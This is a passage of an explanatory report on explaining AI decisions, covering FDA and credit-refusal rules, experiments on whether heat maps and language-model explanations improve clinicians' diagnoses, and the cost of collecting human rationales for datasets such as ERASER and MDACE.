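American law encourages explanations of medical software by offering an exemption from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains the test, which Congress created in 2016. Software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
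- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and written reports.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Meeting the last condition is optional. Software that fails it remains a device under FDA oversight, and the exemption gives patients no right to an explanation whether or not the software meets the condition.

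The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable the review in other ways. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software, with enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. In one example, software uses published guidelines to suggest treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each.

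Explaining a recommendation to a doctor is easy when the software applies criteria the doctor could look up, but a neural network may have no such list. The FDA accepts AI as a method and asks for a summary of the approach with detail suited to the user, but it doesn't specify how much of the model's reasoning the doctor must see.

The fictional pneumonia model could qualify because it reads the radiologist's written finding of consolidation. Software that found the consolidation in the X-ray itself would remain a device, however well it explained its answer. The FDA would tolerate a model that suggested "pneumonia" alone only where other diagnoses were highly improbable. Highlighted phrases would help the doctor check the suggestion, but they would not replace the description of the data and testing.

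Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also says that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, increases in urgent situations. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease could therefore be exempt, while a version that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not be.

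### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms to give specific reasons in writing, or to tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reason(s)". Telling applicants only that they fell short of a qualifying score does not meet this requirement.

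The official interpretations of Regulation B require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors, or five in some cases, that lowered a credit score they used. These factors explain the score, and disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

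The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It also said that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". In 2023 the bureau added that lenders using AI often cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

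The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's legal library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal removed the bureau's advice but left the Act and Regulation B in place. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports that the bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 in May 2026 with much the same message. Because the number and content so closely resemble those of the withdrawn circular, lenders should check the bureau's own publications before relying on the report.

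Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main amendments, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", which allowed claims against practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate.

### One refused loan

In this example with made-up figures, a bank's model awards points for four facts about each applicant, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points. One applicant scores 52.

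| Fact | Her points | Average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 4 | 15 |
| Income | 18 | 21 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 52 | 70 |

Her postcode is clearly the principal reason the bank refused her. She would have scored 63 and received the loan if her postcode had earned average points. If everything except her postcode had earned average points, she would have scored 59, and the bank would still have refused her.

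No court has ruled on this case, so the next table shows how five explanations would probably fare. In the American and GDPR columns, the software decides alone. In the last column, a loan officer weighs the score with other evidence, and Article 86 is assumed to apply.

| What the bank tells her | Regulation B | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our pass mark." | No | No | Unlikely |
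| "Your income was too low." | No | No | Unlikely |
| "Your postcode lowered your score." | Yes | Probably too little | Too little |
| "We scored your postcode, income, time in job and debts. With an average postcode, you would have got the loan." | Yes | Probably | Only if the bank adds how the officer used the score |
| The full scoring formula | Probably not | No | Unlikely |

The statement about income does not satisfy Regulation B because it leaves out the principal reason, even though the model scored her income. Naming the postcode is enough in the United States, but under the GDPR she also needs to know which other data the bank used. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the bank would have to include the officer's own grounds if they were among the main elements of the decision.

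A bank can meet its duty to give reasons for a refusal even if the refusal is unfair. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for race, but a notice that names the postcode meets the duty whether or not the bank should have used it.

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules prescribes a technical method for finding the reasons. This hardly matters for a simple points system, but a more complex model might refuse applicants only if they both live in a high-risk postcode and have been in their job for less than two years. Changing either fact would then reverse a refusal. One method might report only the job, because that is easier to change, and another might give both facts equal weight. Under Regulation B, the lender should probably disclose both, because it cannot omit a principal reason. The CJEU's suggestion about different data does not settle which changes a company should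 report.

How faithfully a reason must reflect the model is also disputed. The CFPB's 2022 position was strict, but it is no longer official guidance, and Regulation B does not specify how closely an approximation must match the model. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", yet a statement about how different data would have changed the result can be true without revealing anything about the model's internal steps. The FDA test focuses more on whether the clinician can judge the recommendation independently.

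Ankolekar notes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice, and proposes judging explanations by whether patients can use them. Usable explanations would improve on technical documents nobody understands, but patients might also find a plausible but unfaithful explanation easy to use. The European consumer organisation BEUC sets a different test in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

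Even a strict standard would be hard for the person concerned to enforce. The Vienna court asked whether CK had to receive enough information to verify that the decision was based on the explanation given. The CJEU did not include this requirement in its answer, but it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result that lost her the contract, if this differed from the favourable one it had sent her. CK cannot demand the formula to check the explanation herself, although data protection authorities can demand the information they need to investigate.

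## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Rules that require reasons assume that people can use those reasons. The FDA's exemption, for example, assumes that clinicians will not rely too heavily on a recommendation if they can review the basis for it. Researchers have tested such assumptions by giving people medical cases with different kinds of help and counting the correct diagnoses.

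A fair test of explanations compares doctors who receive a prediction and an explanation with doctors who receive only the prediction, not with unaided doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, describes a study that shows how much the choice of comparison can change the result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in turn. They were right in 82.5% of cases without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map.

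The prediction and heat map together added 6 percentage points compared with no AI. The heat map accounted for only 0.8 of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the heat maps led surgeons to change a diagnosis, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless cite the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect. They count 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions with explanations, but the comparison could be with either no AI or AI without explanations. The total is therefore weak evidence of what explanations add. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias.

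### Heat maps and biased models

Most of the reviewed studies used heat maps or similar scores for parts of the input, and the more rigorous ones found little benefit. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when the AI's predictions came with coloured maps. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians did worse with more detailed versions of the AI's output, such as those with maps of the tumour's location, than with the simplest version. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for Covid-19 during routine work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A different trial at three centres reported better diagnoses, so the emergency department result may not hold elsewhere.

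A heat map could still be worth having if it exposed a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw predictions from a standard model for some cases and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased version diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Randomly selected participants also saw heat maps.

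Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps.

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and even this could be chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heat maps may have given some protection but not complete protection. The participants worked from written cases, and examining patients in person might have given them other reasons to doubt the model.

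The loss of 11.3 points is a direct measurement of automation bias, since these clinicians did better with no advice. Heat maps also failed to reduce this bias in other experiments. Ud Din and colleagues describe one with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because the researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. Heat maps, with or without numerical descriptions, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the highlighted regions when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which may explain these results.

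### Explanations trained on dermatologists' reasons

As Ghassemi and colleagues objected, a heat map leaves the doctor to guess what the model found in the highlighted region. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to remove the guesswork with human rationales. They gave 14 dermatologists 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles, along with the biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For each image, the dermatologists picked from a fixed list the features that explained the diagnosis, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlined where they saw them. At least two dermatologists annotated each mole or melanoma.

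The researchers then used supervised rationalization. Their model learned to predict the features, and it diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that indicated melanoma. During training, they also compared the model's heat map for each feature with the dermatologists' outlines. The quantity that training tried to reduce was:

total error = error in naming features + 10 × (1 − overlap)

The overlap between a heat map and an outline is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. If the heat map covers 100 pixels, the outline covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 2 × 40 / 160 = 0.5. Overlap ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The finished system could name a feature and mark its position, so a dermatologist could look for it in the image.

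The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a person diagnoses correctly. The clinicians scored 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with predictions and 73.2% with predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

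The clinicians' attitudes changed much more than their accuracy. Explanations raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it in 67.9% of cases if they saw an explanation and 63.0% if they saw only its prediction. That increase was not significant either, but it gives no evidence that the explanations helped them catch errors.

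Clinicians trusted the system more when it named the same features they had chosen for melanomas, but not for harmless moles. For the moles, the model often gave the reason "melanoma simulator", which many participants disagreed with. It had learned this from one annotator, who used the label to explain most of the moles, so a model trained on human rationales can evidently pick up one annotator's habits.

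The team found a larger gain a year later in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with predictions alone, and later diagnosed the same images with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. On 16 images, that 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Scores rose for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20.

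Several things had changed since the first study. The new model was more accurate (86.5% versus 81%) because it had also learned from images without feature annotations. It displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the old model displayed every feature it predicted, however uncertain. Participants gave only a diagnosis, while those in the first study also rated their confidence and trust. Chanda and colleagues mention all these differences, but no experiment has tested their effects separately.

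The two results may not differ much. Judging by the reported statistics, the first study is compatible with a true gain of nearly 3 points. In the second study, a smaller group of 25 dermatologists used a dedicated eye-tracking device. Their scores rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant in a group of that size.

The order of the phases is a more serious weakness. Everyone in the second study saw the explanations last, after judging each image once. The researchers reply that doctors have a poor memory for medical images, but their evidence comes from radiology. Even dermatologists who had forgotten the images may have improved with practice or learned how far to trust the AI. Reversing the order for half of the participants could rule this out.

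### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write an explanation for any prediction without annotated features. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

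The first experiment had 623 participants with no medical background. They each saw 12 images and decided whether each image showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. All participants saw the AI's prediction with a confidence level. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either nothing more or also a heat map, similar images that shared the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation.

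One model made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a separate language model that can read images, wrote explanations supporting them. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their unaided answers.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
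| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. If people could use an explanation to judge the AI's answer, their accuracy would have risen in the first column and fallen less in the second. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did. The differences in the last column were not significant.

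Participants were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness for diagnosis. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated low. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT's news office, Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

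In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look irregular. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented features, but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person can confirm that the mole is uneven, but cannot tell whether it is uneven enough to matter.

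The average also makes the AI's help as a whole look better than it was. Participants improved by about 6 points overall, and by about 11 points at recognising harmless moles. Since half of the images showed moles, the improvement on melanomas, where a mistake is more dangerous, must have been only about 1 point.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 images of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Unaided, they put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the published gains as 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation.

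Zewe writes that physicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant. Its confidence interval ran from about 21 points worse with the explanation to about 4 points better. The experiment gives no reason to expect written explanations to make physicians more accurate, but it does not show that they do harm.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without lowering their score. The lay participants started at about 70% accuracy, so their losses were easier to see.

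The researchers made a fairer comparison by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if those participants were right about some of the cases the AI got right but none of the cases it got wrong. More of the students than of the physicians fell into this group. This supports the idea that experience helps, though the definition also includes people who ignored the AI and did not know the answer.

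Written explanations may still have helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. But the comparison was with no AI, so part of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanations.

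### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists.

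Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the single diagnosis. The second difference was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

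The groups also received advice of different quality, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers. It was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) when it reasoned step by step and in 15 (75%) when it gave a single diagnosis. That extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if the radiologists followed it.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. They first used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and step-by-step reasoning still performed better than the other two forms. They then looked only at cases in which all three forms were equally correct or equally incorrect, and found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They point out that this second test excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. It also leaves fewer cases, which makes a real effect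 harder to detect. But in the excluded cases, some radiologists received better answers than others, so those cases cannot show what the reasoning itself added.

The researchers believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. This can be checked against their own figures in the table, which gives the share of cases in which the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or GPT-4's first choice when it gave a list.

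| Form of output | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no more often than with the single diagnosis. When the explanation was wrong too, they accepted about 30% of the wrong answers in both groups. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time even when the reasoning contained mistakes. If they had been using the reasoning to check the answer, they should have agreed with the model less often when its reasoning was flawed.

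The list may have done harm by looking complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who reads five named possibilities is less likely to think of a sixth. Doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, so a format may be unsafe even when doctors are used to it.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some participants diagnosed each image themselves and then saw the output. Others saw the output first, gave an answer, and then reconsidered with the output hidden. Once both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy was almost identical, for both lay people and physicians.

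Among lay people, the share who counted as deferential was about 8 percentage points higher when the AI came first, though this difference was not significant. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in the physicians' resistance to bad advice. The warning is reasonable, but the estimate is uncertain because the groups were small. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference represents three or four people.

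Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and did little if they saw them afterwards. Both could be right, because a doctor who has already decided is less likely to be swayed by the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to benefit from its correct suggestions.

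### Why the results differ

The model's error rate explains part of the disagreement. Suppose an explanation does nothing except make people follow the AI more often. It will still raise their average accuracy if the AI is right often enough, and lower it otherwise. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

change in accuracy = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

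The next table applies this to the lay participants. It uses their measured gain of 8.6 points and loss of 14.6 points with the prediction alone, and their gain of 13.4 points and loss of 21.1 points with a written explanation.

| How often the AI is right | Prediction alone | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

The written explanation does better than the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would treat a poor model as they treated this one, but they might learn to distrust it. Even so, it shows why a gain in average accuracy is not evidence that people have got better at judging the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the doctor used reasons both to catch more errors and to reject fewer correct answers, while the lay participants only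 rejected fewer correct answers.

The same doubt applies to the two studies that favour explanations. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have gained by agreeing with it more. In the second melanoma study, the model scored 86.5% on its own test images, and the dermatologists scored 79.9% with its predictions. In the cases with eye-tracking data, the dermatologists agreed with the model 85.5% of the time before they saw explanations and 87.4% afterwards. Following a more accurate model makes people right more often, but it doesn't protect them from the model's errors.

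Expertise matters because it gives the reader something to check the explanation against. A physician usually has a diagnosis in mind and can test the AI's reasons against it, while a lay person may use the same reasons to form an opinion, as Xu told Zewe. But the relevant expertise may be narrow. In their first study, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, gained the most from explanations. Accuracy fell most among those who rarely used the instrument. The second study found no such link, but it measured experience by years in dermatology, and a dermatologist can practise for years while rarely using the instrument.

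Experts also need explanations they can check against the case. In a prostate-imaging example from the review by Ud Din and colleagues, ten radiologists found heat maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, partly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a different study of the same task, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations that used medical concepts. The studies were very small and differed in design, so the comparison only suggests that checkable explanations help.

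Naming a feature does not make the doctor look for evidence against the diagnosis. In one study in the review, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. Compliance was similar across all the explanation formats they saw, including scores for the importance of each feature.

Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations reduce automation bias. Two found that explanations made it worse, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found an improvement. Both successful designs made the doctor compare alternatives. One showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and the other gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

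## What does it cost to collect human rationales?

Chanda and colleagues started with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses of melanoma, but they needed dermatologists to mark the reasons. Many other fields also have labels without recorded reasons. Hospitals assign billing codes to get paid, and customers rate products to share an opinion. Researchers can use these codes and ratings as labels at no extra cost, but hardly anyone records which words justified them.

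The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used are an extreme case, because only about one in 1,600 has evidence annotations. Stanford's *Web data* page lists 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users of the website BeerAdvocate. Each reviewer scored a beer's appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression, and wrote a short text. According to Lei and colleagues, 994 of the reviews are annotated.

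Even those annotations are not quite rationales. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, by McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, introduced the ratings data, and its annotations mark which aspect of the beer each sentence covers. A sentence about the smell may not explain why the smell got four stars. Free labels also depend on the data's owner allowing their use. Stanford no longer distributes the reviews, at BeerAdvocate's request, and Wiegreffe and Marasović left them out of their survey of datasets for that reason.

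Medicine has the same gap. MIMIC-III, a research database from the critical care units of an American hospital, contains clinical notes and billing codes. But Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) point out in *MDACE* that it doesn't link the codes to the passages that support them. A widely used training set from this database has 47,719 coded records, none of which came with a rationale.

### Which datasets have human rationales?

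The ERASER benchmark consists of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The table gives their approximate sizes and the average length of their texts in tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. The last column shows how well people agreed on the evidence, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Question for the annotator | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Agreement |
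|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 9,900 | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article yes or no? | 10,700 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a source support or refute a claim? | 110,200 | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 32,100 | 303 | 0.73 |
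| CoS-E | Which answer fits a common-sense question? | 10,900 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 568,900 | 16 | 0.74 |

The largest dataset, e-SNLI, has the shortest texts. Each example is a pair of sentences about an everyday scene, which anyone who reads English can judge quickly. Judging the examples with the longest texts requires an understanding of clinical trials.

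A dataset can also have more examples than rationales that people marked. MultiRC's 32,100 examples come from only 539 documents. Its annotators marked evidence once for each question, and DeYoung and colleagues then turned each possible answer to that question into a separate example with the same rationale.

The agreement figures are probably also a little high. For BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own. For Evidence Inference, they had only one medical professional mark all the evidence in each article. They expected experts to agree, but did not test this.

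The same pattern holds more widely. Of the 65 datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović listed in 2021, seven had experts among their annotators, and three of those were versions of Evidence Inference. The largest of the seven, a translation dataset, has about 14,000 examples. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments, produced several datasets with more than 100,000 examples.

Rationales are occasionally free. Professional fact-checkers publish their reasoning, so the 12,836 explanations in the LIAR-PLUS dataset could be copied from the concluding paragraphs of fact-checking articles. In law, a dataset of about 11,000 cases on alleged human rights violations combines automatic extraction with expert annotation. Rationales may therefore be less scarce in fields where professionals must write down their reasons than in fields where they only enter a code.

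Since that review, medicine has gained several expert datasets, including MDACE in 2023, DiReCT in 2024 and the dermatologists' marks on melanoma images. But *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) described MDACE as "among the very few public resources" that mark the evidence for codes in long clinical notes. Cheng and colleagues mention many private collections for medical coding, but outside researchers cannot use them.

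### What annotators charged and how long they took

The most detailed published prices come from ERASER and date from around 2019. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the test documents. They used Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, for the film reviews and clinical trials, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, for BoolQ.

| Documents | Annotators | Time per document | Pay per document | Hourly rate |
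|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 5 minutes | $0.71 | $8.50 |
| Wikipedia articles (BoolQ) | Crowd workers | 21 minutes | $1.50 | $4.29 |
| Clinical-trial articles | Medical professionals | 31 minutes | $13.00 | about $25 |

One reading of a clinical-trial article cost about 18 times as much as one reading of a film review, mainly because it took about six times as long. The hourly rate was only three times as high. If the documents were of average length for their datasets, the medical professionals and the film-review readers both read about 155 tokens a minute, so the extra time came from the articles' length.

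BoolQ does not fit this pattern. The chosen articles had only 800 to 1,500 tokens but took 21 minutes each. Mechanical Turk's timings may include breaks, or finding all the evidence for a specific question may be harder than marking praise and complaints in a review. DeYoung and colleagues had expected the task to be quicker and say the low hourly pay was unintended. Paying three people to read each article cost $4.50 in total. At the hourly rate paid for annotating film reviews, it would have cost almost $9.

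Costs are lower when annotators need to mark only enough evidence to support an answer. Evidence Inference was originally built this way by Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. They hired 16 doctors through Upwork and divided the work into three steps:

1. One doctor read an article and wrote questions about it, such as whether a diabetes drug lowered a certain measurement more than another drug did. The doctor also answered each question and marked a supporting passage. This cost 99 cents per question.
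2. A second doctor answered the question independently and marked a passage. This took 2.54 minutes and cost 58 cents.
3. A third doctor checked the question, both answers and both passages, for 27 cents.

The total cost was $1.84 per question, or about $18,700 for all 10,137 questions. That excludes some of the startup work. The doctors rejected 31% of the articles they considered, mostly because the articles did not describe randomised trials. They also could not rely on abstracts, which contained the marked evidence only 40.5% of the time.

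Training the annotators also took effort. In a pilot, three doctors answered 93 questions, and their agreement was only 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Lehman and colleagues gave each doctor personal feedback, agreement on the same questions rose to 0.84. On 113 new questions it was 0.75. These figures measure agreement on the answers, not the marked passages, but they show that hiring experts does not guarantee consistent annotations. The final check was cheap and rejected 6.7% of the answers and 7.1% of the passages.

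### Fifty thousand documents

These prices give a sense of what it would cost to add rationales to a training set the size of the one from MIMIC-III. The calculation is:

- hours = documents × minutes per document / 60
- cost = documents × price per document

Annotating 50,000 documents at 31 minutes and $13 each would take about 25,800 hours and cost $650,000. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 14 years. The next table compares this with cheaper and more expensive ways of annotating clinical trials.

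| Work on 50,000 items | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one question and mark enough evidence | 2,100 | $29,000 |
| The same, with a check by another doctor | 2,900 | $42,500 |
| Mark all the evidence in an article | 25,800 | $650,000 |
| The same, with two annotators per article | 51,700 | $1,300,000 |

The first two rows don't include the work of writing the questions. In these rows, each question also takes less work on average because the dataset has about four per article, and a doctor who has answered one already knows where to find the results table.

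The hours are a better guide to the cost of a new project than the dollar figures, which record what past projects paid. Doctors on Upwork accepted between $14 and $19 an hour for Evidence Inference, far less than an American hospital pays its own doctors. At $100 an hour, the 25,800 hours in the third row would cost about $2.6 million. None of these figures includes recruitment, software or the researchers' time, and all of them are for marking done by people. Language models can do it more cheaply, but their rationales may not be an adequate substitute.

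### The MDACE medical coding project

Medical coders read a patient's chart and assign codes for the diagnoses and procedures. Many hospitals use software that suggests codes, and Cheng and colleagues explain that this software has to show the text that justifies each one. Billing depends on this justification. For example, a doctor's bill must include a diagnosis that makes the treatment medically necessary, or the insurer may not pay. But without a public dataset in which the evidence for codes was marked, researchers could only show a few examples where a model's highlights looked reasonable.

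Cheng and colleagues, most of whom worked at the health software company 3M Health Information Systems, set out to create one from MIMIC-III. They could not use ordinary crowd workers. The American version of the ICD-10 diagnosis codes has about 70,000 entries, and Motzfeldt and colleagues note that its official guidelines run to 115 pages. The word "sepsis" appears 39 times in the code list, and the right code depends on the cause.

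Four professional coders were hired to work in two teams. Two specialised in inpatient coding, which covers a hospital stay, and two in professional-fee coding, which covers the services of individual doctors and uses an additional set of about 10,000 procedure codes. Few coders have experience in both.

Cheng and colleagues had coders code each MIMIC-III chart from scratch, highlighting phrases in the notes and attaching a code to each. Afterwards, the coders could compare their work with the original codes and search again for evidence they had missed. The researchers considered it impractical to start from the original codes and ask coders to find evidence for each, because each record has many notes and codes, and coders often disagree about which codes are right. MIMIC-III also used an older version of the codes.

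The project lasted two months. The inpatient team finished 302 charts and marked 3,934 passages. The professional-fee team finished only 52 of those charts but marked 5,563 passages. The passages averaged about two tokens, but finding them meant searching charts that averaged more than 11,000 tokens for the professional-fee team and 19,000 for the inpatient team.

#### How far the coders agreed

Before the main work began, the two coders in each team independently annotated the same three charts. They then reviewed each other's work and discussed their differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

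| Team | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Professional fee | 0.24 | 0.96 |

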